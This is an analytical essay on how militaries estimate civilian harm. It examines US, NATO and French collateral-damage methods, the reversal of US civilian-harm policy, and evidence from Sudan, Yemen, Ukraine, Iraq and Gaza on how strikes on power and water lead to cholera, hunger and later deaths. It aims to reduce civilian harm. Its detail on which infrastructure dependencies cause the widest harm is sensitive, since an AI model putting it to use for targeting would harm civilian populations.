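American staff use an intelligence database to draw up the no-strike list of protected places, and the commander responsible for the region approves the list. Category I contains the most sensitive places, including hospitals, schools, dams, nuclear power stations and water treatment plants. Category II includes homes, markets and most other utilities.

In the invented example, the no-strike list protects the pumps but may not protect the substation that powers them. Every American no-strike list must start from a core set of categories, which includes water supply facilities such as pumping stations. Electrical substations are in Category II and outside the core set, so they are on the list only if a commander adds them.

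This is hard to notice from the list because a minimum entry needs only the object's name, identifying codes, category and coordinates, not its power source or the number of people who rely on it. The rule for power lines has a similar gap. Analysts must consider a line near the target that carries electricity to civilians. But if they cannot keep the weapon's effects away from the line, and nothing else is at risk, the final estimate is still "5 Low", however many homes lose power.

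A dual-use target goes to level 5 regardless of what stands near it. The analyst must then treat everyone inside as a civilian casualty unless there is more specific intelligence. The city's dependence on the substation therefore triggers a closer analysis, but that analysis counts only the people at the site and in the buildings around it.

### Running the substation through the method

Suppose the staff have identified the substation correctly and the rules of engagement allow an attack. No homes lie within the hazard area, and there is no risk of a toxic cloud or a flood. Because the substation is dual-use, the analyst goes to level 5.

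The only occupied building is a 4,000-square-foot control room that lies entirely within the radius. The density table gives 0.4 people per 1,000 square feet during the day, and the casualty factor for a dual-use building is 1. The estimate is 4 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 casualties, which the analyst rounds up to 2. These inputs are invented. The formula doesn't separate the dead from the wounded, so to be cautious, the example counts both casualties as deaths.

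If the operation's limit were 5, the result would be "5 Low". The result would be the same if the substation supplied four million people instead of 400,000, or if repairs took ten weeks instead of two days. The worksheet has columns for a building's length, width and number of floors, but none for the number of people it serves or how long they would go without water.

Even when the estimate is low, the decision may not rest with the local commander. Under a separate review process, commanders must refer a target upwards as "sensitive" if they expect political consequences or other serious adverse effects above limits set for the operation. Senior officials could then consider the effect on the city's water supply, but only if someone had already found out that the substation powers the pumps.

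### What NATO and French doctrine add

NATO's written doctrine goes further. NATO asks its targeting staff to assess "higher order effects", and its handbook on protecting civilians makes access to basic needs a concern for military planners. This gives a targeting officer good grounds to consult a water engineer, but the doctrine doesn't provide a standard calculation like the one at level 5.

*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), issued by CICDE, the French forces' joint doctrine centre, calls for "a particular effort" to estimate indirect consequences for civilians, such as those of a strike on a power plant that supplies a hospital. But two pages later it defines the estimate more narrowly, as the probability of injuring or killing people directly with a weapon or "indirectly, from the damage of a structure". That definition counts a man crushed by a falling wall as an indirect casualty,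 but it does not clearly include a patient who dies because the hospital loses power.

CICDE leaves the Defence Staff in Paris to set the acceptable probability of death, and gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as examples. Those percentages make sense for a few people near a target but would be a poor guide to harm across a city. If each of the 400,000 people in the substation city faced a 0.1 per cent probability of death, the expected number of deaths would be 400.

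### The American civilian-harm policy and its reversal

The United States tried to address wider harm through a separate policy. In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, approved an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due for completion by September 2025. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) made the policy a standing instruction, and the Joint Chiefs issued more detailed guidance in July 2024. Under the 2023 instruction, efforts to reduce civilian harm should also consider, where practicable, harm to the infrastructure and essential services that civilians depend on, which would include the city's pumps.

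By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the 166 posts planned to carry out the policy, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, or CIVIC (2024). A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and supported the regional commands. The department also revised its targeting doctrine and made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for analysing the "civilian environment".

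Little of this had reached target planning by early 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the commands' intelligence products did not include knowledge of the civilian environment. Only three of ten commands provided evidence that they had at least partly addressed the civilian environment in their plans. Slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee contributed. The committee did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and as far as the inspectors could establish, it has not met since.

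In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing the Center of Excellence or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents, and commands moved staff to other work. By the end of September the Center had nine staff, according to the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). Some commands kept part of their civilian-harm work.

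As of April 2026, the Secretary had not announced a decision on the proposals. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives and might not be complying with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have. The Joint Staff replied that the department already complies with federal law. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, said that the department did not need a plan to ensure compliance and that a review of the policy would finish by 31 December 2026.

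Supporters of the reversal object to the policy itself. The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* argues that civilians suffer because America's enemies start wars, target civilians and use human shields, and that the policy restricts American forces more than the law requires. Even if that is right, a commander must follow the proportionality rule and cannot apply it properly without knowing what the substation supplies. Officials in the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that cutting these specialists also raises the risk of failed strikes, wasted munitions and damaged alliances.

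An article in Lawfare links the reversal to two American strikes, one on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, and another on a migrant detention centre in Yemen. Both are grave cases of direct harm, so they do not show whether targeting staff now pay less attention to power and water.

### The lesson of effects-based operations

The main professional objection to estimating later deaths is that the armed forces have already tried to predict distant effects and given up. From the 1990s, American planners developed an approach called effects-based operations, in which they chose targets based on how an attack was meant to change the enemy's behaviour. For example, they might plan to cut a capital's electricity in the hope that the enemy's leaders would lose control of their forces and agree to negotiate. They modelled the enemy's politics, economy, society and infrastructure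 as one system and tried to trace second- and third-order effects through it.

In August 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, ordered his command to stop using the approach. He wrote that it assumed a level of predictability nobody could achieve and required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could have. People adapt, so a society under attack does not respond predictably. If staff could not predict these effects when their own plans depended on them, a sceptic may doubt that they can predict deaths from disease in a foreign city.

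This is a serious objection, but it applies less strongly to estimates meant to protect civilians, because they need less precision. A plan to force a government to negotiate by cutting its electricity fails if the government holds out, whereas even a rough estimate of civilian harm can be useful. Suppose the staff can estimate only that losing the pumps would probably kill between 20 and 200 people. That range is too wide for most planning, but its lower end is ten times the standard estimate of 2, which would give any commander reason to look for another way to disable the headquarters.

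Predicting civilian harm is also different from predicting an enemy's decisions. Mattis accepted that parts of the approach were useful for "closed systems", where analysts can measure the effects. A substation powering a pump is much closer to a closed system than a government deciding whether to surrender. An engineer can say whether the pump has a generator and how long the fuel will last. Illness is harder to predict, because people may boil their water or leave the city, but predicting it doesn't require guessing what the enemy's leaders are thinking.

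The attacker in the example also relies on an indirect effect, because the strike has military value only if damage to the substation cuts power to the headquarters and the outage disrupts work there. Staff who are confident enough in that chain to justify the attack cannot dismiss the effect on the pumps as unknowable, since the same substation supplies both.

Lower precision is not always enough. If the estimate ran from 0 to 200 deaths, the commander could not tell from it whether the harm was likely to be excessive, and a staff that presented the midpoint of 100 as its forecast would repeat the mistake Mattis described. The staff would do better to report the whole range and find out why it is so wide. If most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the pumps have a backup generator, one more intelligence request might settle that before the strike.

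## Tracing damage to power, water and food systems through to illness and hunger

A backup generator is only one of the things that could keep damage to the substation from making people ill. To find the others, an assessor traces the effects of the damage, asking at each step what depends on the thing that has failed, how long people can manage without it and what they will do instead. In the invented city, the pumps lose power, the taps run dry, and people drink whatever water they can find and get sick. Full storage tanks or a stock of chlorine tablets could also prevent that illness.

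### What a service depends on

The first steps from damage to illness and hunger are mostly a matter of engineering. *The impact of explosive weapons on urban services* (Zeitoun and Talhami, 2017) describes them using the ICRC's experience of supporting utilities in Gaza, Iraq and Syria. According to the paper, every service needs hardware, people and consumables. A waterworks needs pumps and pipes, staff who can run them, and supplies such as fuel and chlorine. An assessor who checks only whether the blast would reach the pumps will therefore miss most of the ways the water supply could fail.

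How far the effect spreads depends mainly on where in the system the damage occurs. Zeitoun and Talhami use "upstream" for the parts that produce a service, such as a water treatment plant. Midstream parts store the product or carry it in bulk, and downstream parts deliver it to streets and buildings. Upstream damage can affect everyone the service reaches. A broken household connection affects one building, although it can be devastating for the family inside.

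In this scheme a substation is midstream in the electricity system, so a strike on it might cut power to only part of the city. But the pumps it powers are upstream in the water system, and if they stop, everyone who relies on the waterworks may lose water. The assessor therefore has to work out where the damage falls in each service that the substation supplies.

How long the effect lasts depends mainly on the condition of the service beforehand. Zeitoun and Talhami divide this into spare capacity and the ability to respond, which includes trained staff, stocks of parts and emergency plans. They suspect the ability to respond matters more. Basra's water system in 2004 may have had more duplicate equipment than Geneva's has now, but Geneva has better-maintained equipment and more reliable supplies, so they would expect Geneva's system to recover faster.

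A utility can sometimes install temporary tanks within hours or days and repair a neighbourhood reservoir within weeks, but restoring a pumping station can take more than a year if the parts have to come from abroad. Temporary tanks hold much less water than reservoirs. A reservoir for 250,000 people may hold 5,000 cubic metres, while most rapid-deployment tanks hold no more than 95, so replacing the reservoir's full capacity would take more than 50 of them.

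Damage can also get worse without another attack. In one of Zeitoun and Talhami's examples, a treatment plant has six main pumps and normally runs four. An attack destroys three, which cuts the maximum supply to 25 per cent below normal. An assessment that stopped at the first day would record only that loss. But the three surviving pumps now have to run continuously, so they wear out early, and the whole city may later lose its water.

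Zeitoun and Talhami conclude that the effects on services are easier to foresee than people think, because engineers can usually identify the most important installations. This conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. Their table of likely outcomes even shows some outages lasting longer where spare capacity is high than where it is medium, given the same ability to respond. Their scheme helps identify which questions to ask, but a commander can't use it to predict how many days a water outage will last. They also note that effects on public health may not be confined to the same area and period as effects on the service itself.

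### The three levels, filled in for the city

UNIDIR's three levels of effects turn the chain into a list of things to measure. UNIDIR has published two sets of indicators, which Morais Figueiredo and Young, in *Understanding Civilian Harm from the Indirect or Reverberating Effects*, summarise. The first set covers casualties, city infrastructure, health and education. The second covers water and sanitation, food security, the environment and people's livelihoods. For the substation, an assessor might start with these:

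| Level | What to find out | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Which equipment would fail, what it supplies, how long repairs would take | Electricity utility, power engineers, equipment suppliers |
| Loss of service | Hours of pumping, litres of water per person, chlorine at the tap, hospital backup power | Water utility, hospital managers, aid agencies |
| Effect on people | Weekly cases of diarrhoea, malnourished children, infections already circulating | Public health staff, clinics, aid agencies |

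Suppose the waterworks normally delivers 40 million litres a day, or 100 litres for each of the 400,000 residents, and the city's tanks hold 20 million litres. If the waterworks stopped and people kept using water at the normal rate, the tanks would be empty in half a day. If the authorities rationed everyone to 15 litres a day, a common humanitarian minimum, the tanks would last just over three days, ignoring leaks. The assessor therefore needs to know both the size of the tanks and whether the city has a rationing plan.

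If the waterworks had a generator that could run a quarter of the pumps, it would supply 25 litres per person, which is above the minimum. But low pressure lets dirty groundwater seep into leaky pipes, so people could have enough water and it could still make them ill. The table therefore includes chlorine at the tap.

All these figures need a baseline from before the attack, as experts stressed at the 2024 workshop reported by Morais Figueiredo and Young. If diarrhoea cases in the city double every rainy season, a doubling after a rainy-season strike may have nothing to do with the pumps. The baseline should also record whether cholera or typhoid is already present, because dirty water spreads an infection much faster when someone is already carrying it.

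An attacker can't ask the enemy's water company about its system, but it can consult its own engineers and the firms that built or supplied the system, and study satellite images and aid agencies' public reports. Aid agencies may know most about the current state of the pumps, but they have good reasons not to brief one side in a war. Their staff could lose access or become targets, and a list of the installations a city most depends on could help someone who wanted to harm the city.

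Zeitoun and Talhami recommend that specialised engineers work directly and consistently with the targeting staff. In its 2024 recommendations on essential services, the ICRC likewise asks armed forces to learn how a city's services work and depend on one another. An engineer who joins after the staff have chosen a target may have only a few hours to understand a system that took decades to build. Engineers can't forecast epidemics, so the staff also need a public health specialist for the third level.

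### Power stations and cholera in Sudan

The quickest of the documented chains occurred in White Nile State, Sudan. According to *Attack leads to deadly wave of cholera in White Nile* (2025), by the medical charity MSF, a projectile reportedly fired by the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, hit the Rabak power plant on 16 February 2025. The water pumps stopped, and people relied mostly on water from donkey carts. A cholera outbreak began on 20 February and peaked over the next four days. The MSF-supported treatment centre in Kosti admitted more than 2,700 patients, of whom 92 died.

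The timing is consistent with the power cut causing the outbreak, since cholera symptoms usually appear between a few hours and five days after infection. The change in people's drinking water also explains how the power cut could have led to the disease. MSF states that the power cut triggered the outbreak. But without tests of the cart water, or a comparison with a similar town that kept its power, nobody can say how many of the 2,700 patients would have fallen ill anyway.

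Something similar happened on a larger scale around Khartoum three months later. On 14 May the Rapid Support Forces attacked three power stations in Omdurman, across the Nile from the capital, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan reports surge in cholera cases amid Khartoum water crisis* (2025). Slaymen Ammar, MSF's medical coordinator in Khartoum, says in MSF's *Cholera is spreading widely in Khartoum* (2025) that drone attacks had cut electricity to water treatment stations, so they could not supply clean water from the Nile. Residents turned to shallow wells and the river. According to UNICEF's *Over 1 million children at risk as cholera spreads in Sudan’s Khartoum* (2025), reported cholera cases in Khartoum State rose from 90 a day to 815 between 15 and 25 May.

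The attacks almost certainly made this outbreak worse, but they were not its only cause. MSF counted thousands of suspected cases from mid-April, weeks before the strikes of 14 May. Earlier attacks on power plants may explain some of these cases, since UNICEF reports that such attacks continued throughout the previous month. But fighting had also damaged clinics and driven out health workers, and more than 34,000 people had returned since January, mostly to areas with little water or sanitation.

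Some of the ninefold rise may also reflect better counting. The state health ministry had opened 15 new isolation centres, according to allAfrica's *Khartoum State Reports '24 Cholera Deaths in One Day'*, and MSF was helping strengthen disease surveillance. More places to seek treatment mean more recorded cases, even if the number of infections stays the same.

Cholera was also already widespread in Sudan. *Rethinking cholera response* (Ayyad, Izzoddeen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people from the federal health ministry, gives a national total of 83,245 reported cases across 17 states between July 2024 and June 2025. Only 27 per cent were in Khartoum State. *From evidence to action*, a study of where Sudan should concentrate its cholera work, points to displacement, damaged health care and seasonal flooding as well as unsafe water.

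Although these other causes make it harder to say how many cases the strikes produced, they also make the danger more foreseeable. Anyone planning to cut Omdurman's power in May 2025 could have known that Sudan had a cholera epidemic, and that an outbreak had begun in February four days after an attack on another power plant there stopped the water pumps.

### Air raids and cholera in Yemen

Yemen reported more than 2.1 million cholera cases between September 2016 and December 2019. *Association between air raids and reported incidence of cholera in Yemen* (Tarnas, Al-Dheeb and colleagues, 2023) compared weekly cases across the country's governorates with the number of air raids in the previous three months, controlling for rainfall, temperature, population and economic conditions. Governorates with at least 76 raids had about twice the cholera incidence of those with none (95 per cent confidence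 interval 1.59 to 2.69).

The comparison covers far more cases than the Sudanese reports do, but the researchers counted air raids and didn't measure damage to water systems, the step between attack and illness. The risk also didn't rise steadily with the number of raids. It was 1.76 times the baseline after 1 to 4 raids and 1.57 times after 5 to 18. One likely reason is that a single raid on a pumping station can matter more than dozens on a front line. Because the data describe whole governorates, they can't show whether the people who fell ill were the ones who had lost their water.

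A later study, *Nighttime lights as a proxy for conflict intensity and infrastructure recovery* (Tarnas, Vasylyeva and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the missing step by using satellite measurements of light at night as a rough sign of whether infrastructure was working. Adding the recovery of light to the cholera model improved its fit to the data. Cholera risk was lowest in governorates that recovered within 10 months of their darkest point, raised in those that took more than 20 months, and highest in the slowest to recover.

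This is the pattern to expect if the length of an outage matters as well as the initial damage. But light is an imperfect measure. A neighbourhood can go dark because its residents have fled or can't afford diesel, and a governorate that repairs its grid quickly may also have better clinics.

Researchers have also disagreed about the role of rain in Yemen's cholera epidemic. One group linked weekly rainfall to cholera, but *Cholera epidemic in Yemen* (2018), a letter in reply, cast doubt on rain as the main risk factor because the first wave came in winter and the second in summer. War and rain can both contribute, since heavy rain washes sewage into wells and more people drink from wells when war has stopped the pumps.

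### Ukraine's grid and the cold

Ukraine's electricity system has recovered much better than Yemen's. Tarnas, Vasylyeva and colleagues found that average night light fell by 21 per cent in Ukraine after February 2022 and by 53 per cent in Yemen after March 2015. In the last six months of their data, light was back to 81 per cent of its earlier level in Ukraine but 31 per cent in Yemen. They attribute the difference to Ukraine's sturdier infrastructure and stronger international support. This agrees with Zeitoun and Talhami's view that a service's earlier condition determines how long the harm lasts.

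The national averages mask increases in light in some areas under Russian control, including Crimea, where it rose by 67 per cent. Monthly figures also smooth out blackouts of a few hours, which can be fatal for someone who depends on an oxygen machine at home. The data end in June 2024, and Russia kept attacking the grid through the winter of 2025–26, so the recovery seen in the data may not have lasted.

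Damage and loss of power are better documented in Ukraine than the illness that followed. Morais Figueiredo and Young describe a United Nations Development Programme machine-learning model that sorts thousands of reports of damaged Ukrainian infrastructure into nine categories, such as power, health and shelter. The model helps with UNIDIR's first level. Tarnas, Vasylyeva and colleagues tested the link between light and disease in Yemen only.

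An assessment for Ukraine also has to trace the harm from lost heating, which mattered much less in Khartoum. Many city flats get their heat from district systems, which need electricity to pump hot water. When the pumps stop in January, residents risk hypothermia, and carbon monoxide poisoning if they burn fuel indoors. Water can freeze and burst the pipes, so the heating may stay off after the power returns. If the invented city has cold winters, the staff need separate assessments for strikes in July and January.

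### The slower route to famine

Hunger can follow from the same damage, but it takes longer and involves more systems. Closing a city's bakeries for a week does not bring it close to famine. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which UN agencies and governments use to grade food crises, sets three thresholds for famine in an area: at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from hunger combined with disease.

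A population usually reaches that point only after losing several sources of food at once. Farmers need seed, diesel and often electric irrigation pumps, and if they can't plant in spring, the shortage appears at harvest. Traders need markets, passable roads and fuel. Families need money, and McAvoy and colleagues point out that attacks on banking and telecommunications can leave them unable to buy food or collect cash aid. Relief agencies can fill some of the gap if the warring parties let them through.

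MSF's *El Obeid drone attacks* (2026) describes damage to a market, fuel stations, water points and the main power station in the Sudanese city of El Obeid. Petrol reached nearly $15 a litre, and some displaced people in the city's camps had little more than one litre of water a day. Expensive fuel raises the cost of bringing food into a city, pumping water and running a clinic, so an assessor who counts it only as a transport problem will underestimate its effects.

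Famine develops more slowly than cholera because people can delay it by eating stored food, skipping meals, borrowing, selling possessions or buying food elsewhere. These measures also hide the harm, since a family that has sold its last animals may look adequately fed for another month.

Drought, inflation, lost wages and a blockade can also contribute to hunger during a bombing campaign, and often no single strike is enough to cause it alone. Destroying a flour mill may only make bread more expensive in a city with open roads, but it could be disastrous in a besieged city that has grain and no other way to grind it. The assessor should therefore ask what other sources of food people still have, as well as how much food the damaged object supplies.

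Damage to water and food systems can also harm the same people. UNICEF counted 307,000 acutely malnourished children in Khartoum State during the 2025 cholera outbreak, a third of them in two localities at risk of famine. MSF listed one of these, Jebel Aulia, among the areas cholera had hit hard. Malnourished children are more likely to die of diarrhoea, and diarrhoea stops them absorbing the food they do get. If one analyst traces the water damage and another the food damage without sharing their findings, both will underestimate the deaths.

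### Where tracing goes wrong

Some dependencies don't appear on any map of the grid. A waterworks might get its chlorine by road from a factory on the other side of the front line, or its operators might control remote pumps over the mobile phone network. Harm can also occur outside the area under study. Morais Figueiredo and Young note that when an attack destroys a hospital, its patients may overwhelm hospitals in neighbouring towns. An assessor who looks only at the damaged hospital's own district would miss the deaths in those towns.

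Improvised repairs lead analysts to overestimate harm in some cases and underestimate it in others. The Al Manara water treatment plant serves more than a million people in and around Omdurman, and UNICEF provided a generator to keep it running. An analyst who had a list of damaged power stations but didn't know about the generator would assume that the plant had stopped. In Iraq in the 1990s, treatment plants designed for chlorine gas used chlorine tablets instead. The water kept flowing, but Zeitoun and Talhami note that nobody could be sure it was safe. The donkey carts in White Nile were also an improvised repair, and to control the cholera, the health ministry banned them from carrying water.

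Few databases record arrangements like these. Local engineers and health workers usually know about them, but an attack may also cut off their phones. McAvoy and colleagues warn that people who lose telecommunications can't report what is happening to them. A district that reports no illness may therefore be coping well or may be unable to call for help.

Several strikes can also combine to do damage that no single assessment predicts. A water treatment plant might have six pumps but need only four. A first strike destroys two, and the military planners correctly expect no loss of water. Months later, another team considers a strike that would destroy two more. Using the plant's original plans, they count six pumps, subtract two and again expect no loss. But the plant would have only two pumps left, and the city would get half its normal supply.

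The arithmetic is wrong however the law treats repeated strikes. By 8 July 2026, monitors had logged at least 141 drone attacks in El Obeid's state, more than half of them since the start of June. In a campaign like that, a baseline can be out of date within days. To get the second answer right, the staff would have to recount the working pumps after every strike, including those by their allies and the enemy.

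## Estimating how many people will die later

Once the staff know how losing the pumps could make people ill, they still need to estimate how many would die, so they can compare that number with the 2 deaths in the standard estimate. They should count only excess deaths, meaning those beyond what the city would have had without the strike.

### The calculation for the substation

A rough estimate needs only three inputs:

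excess deaths = normal deaths per month × proportional rise × number of months

The city normally has 200 deaths a month, so a 5 per cent rise lasting one month means 200 × 0.05 × 1 = 10 excess deaths. The staff don't know how long the damage will last, so they set out several scenarios and give each a probability. All these inputs are assumed.

| Scenario | Probability | Rise in deaths | Duration of the rise | Excess deaths | Probability × deaths |
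|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in two weeks | 0.6 | 5 per cent | 1 month | 10 | 6 |
| Repair in three months | 0.3 | 15 per cent | 4 months | 120 | 36 |
| No repair and an epidemic | 0.1 | 50 per cent | 6 months | 600 | 60 |

In the first two scenarios, deaths stay high for a few weeks after the repair because people who are already ill can still die and infections keep spreading for a time.

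Adding up the last column gives an expected total of 102 deaths, about fifty times the standard estimate. This is an average, and no single scenario produces it. The most likely outcome is 10 deaths, and there is a 90 per cent chance of no more than 120. But 60 of the 102 come from the least likely scenario, an epidemic, so the total depends heavily on the probability the staff give it. If they raised that probability to 0.2 and lowered the chance of a two-week repair to 0.5, the expected total would be 161. Doubling the deaths in the two-week scenario would add only 6 to the original total.

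The formula assumes a steady rate, but real outbreaks rise and fall. Some of the people who die in the first month may have been so frail that they would have died within the year anyway. If so, the excess over the whole year is smaller than the excess over that month. The sum also gives a death in the sixth month the same weight as one in the first, though an AI system's objective may weight them differently. The formula also doesn't determine which of these numbers the commander must use in the proportionality assessment.

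### Counting deaths after the fact

The hardest inputs to justify are the rises of 5, 15 and 50 per cent. Staff can base them on what researchers measured after earlier attacks, or on a projection from local data on disease and health care. They can also multiply the direct deaths by a fixed ratio instead of using the formula.

The measurements mostly come from household surveys. Interviewers visit a random sample of homes, list everyone who lived there before the war and ask what happened to each person. Researchers scale the deaths up to the whole population and subtract the number they would expect in peacetime.

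Statistical models can also work from lists of the dead. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Jamaluddine and colleagues that compared three lists of people killed in Gaza. If few names appear on more than one list, many deaths are probably missing from all of them. The analysis estimated that 64,260 people had died from injuries by the end of June 2024. However, this method needs lists of names, and nobody keeps a list of people who died from indirect causes, such as a pump that stopped working.

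A survey that finds no rise in deaths after a strike is weak evidence that the strike killed nobody later, because even a good survey can miss deaths on the scale of the substation example. Suppose researchers surveyed households totaling 10,000 people, one in 40 of the city's residents. They would expect about 20 normal deaths in the sample over four months, and the three-month repair scenario would add 3. A count of 20 can easily vary by four or five by chance, so the survey would probably not detect the scenario's 120 extra deaths across the city. It would probably detect the epidemic, which would add 15 deaths to a normal 30 over six months. A complete death register would reveal the 120 deaths, but not the 10 in the most likely scenario, because a normal monthly total of 200 varies by about 14 by chance.

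### The ratio of four to one

The quickest method is to multiply the number of direct deaths by a fixed ratio. The most common ratio, four indirect deaths for every direct one, comes from the Geneva Declaration's September 2008 report, *Global Burden of Armed Violence*. According to *How Many Global Deaths from Arms?* (2010), a conference had created the group to promote a global arms trade treaty. The 2008 report found between 3 and 15 indirect deaths for every direct one in most of the conflicts since the early 1990s with good data. It suggested four to one as a reasonable average for conflicts at the time, which implied at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year worldwide.

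The report gave four as an average and explained that the ratio depends on how developed the country was, how long and intense the fighting is, whether people can get basic care, and how much relief arrives. People who quote the average often leave out the range and the reasons for it.

Spagat and colleagues argue that a high ratio of indirect to direct deaths is not inevitable. In Yemen between 2015 and 2019, combat accounted for 67.2 per cent of excess deaths, or about one indirect death for every two direct ones. Of the 13,517 deaths that the Kosovo Memory Book records for the war of 1998–99, just 281 were indirect. The Yemen figure is better evidence because the Kosovo one comes from a register of named victims, which could easily miss a man who died at home of untreated heart disease. Both ratios are far below three to one, the bottom of the 2008 range.

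A ratio drawn from whole wars is even less useful for a single strike. For the substation, a ratio of four later deaths per direct death gives 2 × 4 = 8 later deaths, but under the assumed scenarios the true ratio is 51 to one. If the attacker struck at night, when the control room was empty, the estimate would be 0 × 4 = 0, although the city would lose just as much water. The error is likely to be worst for accurate attacks on infrastructure, because they kill few people at the site and may cut off a service for hundreds of thousands.

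### Iraq after the 1991 bombing

The bombing of Iraq's power system in 1991 is the best-known case of delayed deaths from damaged infrastructure, and it shows how hard such deaths are to count. In *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq*, Ascherio and colleagues (1992) surveyed 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households, chosen to represent the country's population. According to Green Left's *Iraqi children pay for war* (1992), they estimated that the war caused 46,900 deaths among children under five in the eight months after it began. This estimate combines the effects of the war and the trade embargo.

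Daponte, a demographer, instead projected Iraq's population twice, once as if the war had never happened and once with the higher death rates that followed the damage and displacement, and compared the two. She also separated deaths in the war itself, deaths in the violence after it, and deaths due to ruined infrastructure. An unsigned article, *Civilian Casualties in Persian Gulf War* (2010), gives her results as about 3,500 civilian deaths from bombing and some 100,000 from other effects of the war. This summary is second-hand, and "other effects" may include more than disease, but if the figures are even roughly right, the ratio was nearer thirty to one than four to one.

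Writers also often repeat a figure of 70,000 later deaths, which is harder to trace to a calculation. It lies within a range that Greenpeace published in July 1991. According to Green Left's *Gulf War casualties continue* (1991), Greenpeace estimated that bombing and sanctions together had killed between 62,400 and 99,400 civilians, 87 per cent of them after the war ended. Attributing all 70,000 deaths to the attacks on the grid therefore leaves out other causes, including sanctions.

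Later work cast doubt on part of the record of child deaths in Iraq under sanctions. A 1999 review of 22 field studies, *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998*, found no agreement on how far child deaths had risen, why, or who was responsible. *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson 2009) reported that two newer surveys showed no sharp increase in the early 1990s. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli 2017) concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated a survey in 1999 to make sanctions look deadlier.

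Ascherio and colleagues used a different survey, which an international team had carried out eight years before the manipulated one. So the finding of fraud doesn't discredit the figure of 46,900. The newer surveys are a more serious problem for it. An average over several years would dilute an eight-month surge, but 46,900 additional deaths among young children should still have left some trace. The estimate may well be too high, and it would be unwise to treat it as settled.

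Nobody can say how many of the deaths, whatever their true number, resulted from the attacks on the grid, because Iraq suffered bombing, sanctions and violent uprisings in the same year. Without electricity, the water and sewage works could not run properly, and the sanctions made it harder to buy supplies to repair them. The international team's report, CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), called for spare parts for power, water and sewage plants as well as food and medicine. To isolate the effect of the attacks on the grid, researchers would have to estimate how many people would have died if the rest of the war, the sanctions and the uprisings had still happened but the power stations had been spared.

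Even then, some deaths could not be assigned to a single cause. Suppose that in the substation city an outage alone would kill 20 people and an embargo on spare parts alone would kill 10, but the two together would kill 100, because engineers could not get the parts to restore power. Preventing the outage would save 90 people, and lifting the embargo would save 80. Those numbers add up to more than 100 because both include the 70 people who would die only if the outage and the embargo happened together. An attacker who knows about the embargo should therefore estimate how many deaths the strike would add with the embargo in place, which is 90.

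The Iraq case shows that losing electricity can endanger a whole country's water supply, and that later deaths can outnumber those from the bombs. It does not give planners a figure for deaths per power station that they could apply elsewhere.

### Gaza as a test of prediction

The estimates for Iraq were all made after the event, but in February 2024 researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and Johns Hopkins University projected excess deaths in Gaza in advance, covering 7 February to 6 August 2024 under three scenarios. Without epidemics, LSHTM's *Report projects excess deaths due to Gaza crisis* gives 6,550 excess deaths for a ceasefire, 58,260 if the war continued as it was and 74,290 if it escalated. With epidemics, the totals were 11,580, 66,720 and 85,750, according to Michigan Public (2024).

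Most of those deaths were from injuries. In the worst case, Johns Hopkins Center for Humanitarian Health's *Gaza health crisis could kill 8,000 more by August* attributes 68,650 deaths to trauma, which leaves about 17,000 from other causes. A fair test of how well the researchers foresaw delayed harm must use only the non-trauma deaths.

Abukmail, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the chronic illness part of the model in *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime*. They began with the number of people in Gaza who had heart disease, diabetes, kidney failure or cancer before the war. They assumed what share of patients would still get treatment in each scenario, took death rates with and without treatment from published studies, and ran the model 1,000 times with different values. Then they subtracted the deaths they would have expected in peacetime. If the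 war continued as it was, the model projected 2,480 excess deaths over the six months, 1,954 of them from ischaemic heart disease. Staff could use the same approach for patients in the substation city who depend on dialysis or refrigerated insulin.

The projection for infections was much less certain. *Projecting excess mortality due to infectious diseases during a crisis* combined a model of how diseases spread with experts' estimates of how likely each epidemic was. It projected 8,500 epidemic deaths over the first ten months of the war under the middle scenario, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 100,300. The interval is wide because most of the uncertainty was about whether an epidemic would start, which is also the largest uncertainty about the substation.

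In July 2024 three doctors, Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, used the simpler method in *Counting the dead in Gaza*, a letter to The Lancet. They applied the ratio of four to one to a count of about 37,000 direct deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims* quotes their conclusion that "up to 186,000 or even more deaths could be attributable" to the war. About 149,000 of the 186,000 would be indirect.

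Spagat and colleagues then surveyed 2,000 households to find out how many people had died. The households had 9,729 members before the war, and interviewers visited them between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 63,600 to 86,800) and 16,300 non-violent deaths. Subtracting the 7,716 non-violent deaths they expected in peacetime left about 8,540 excess deaths (interval 4,540 to 12,500), or roughly one indirect death for every nine violent ones.

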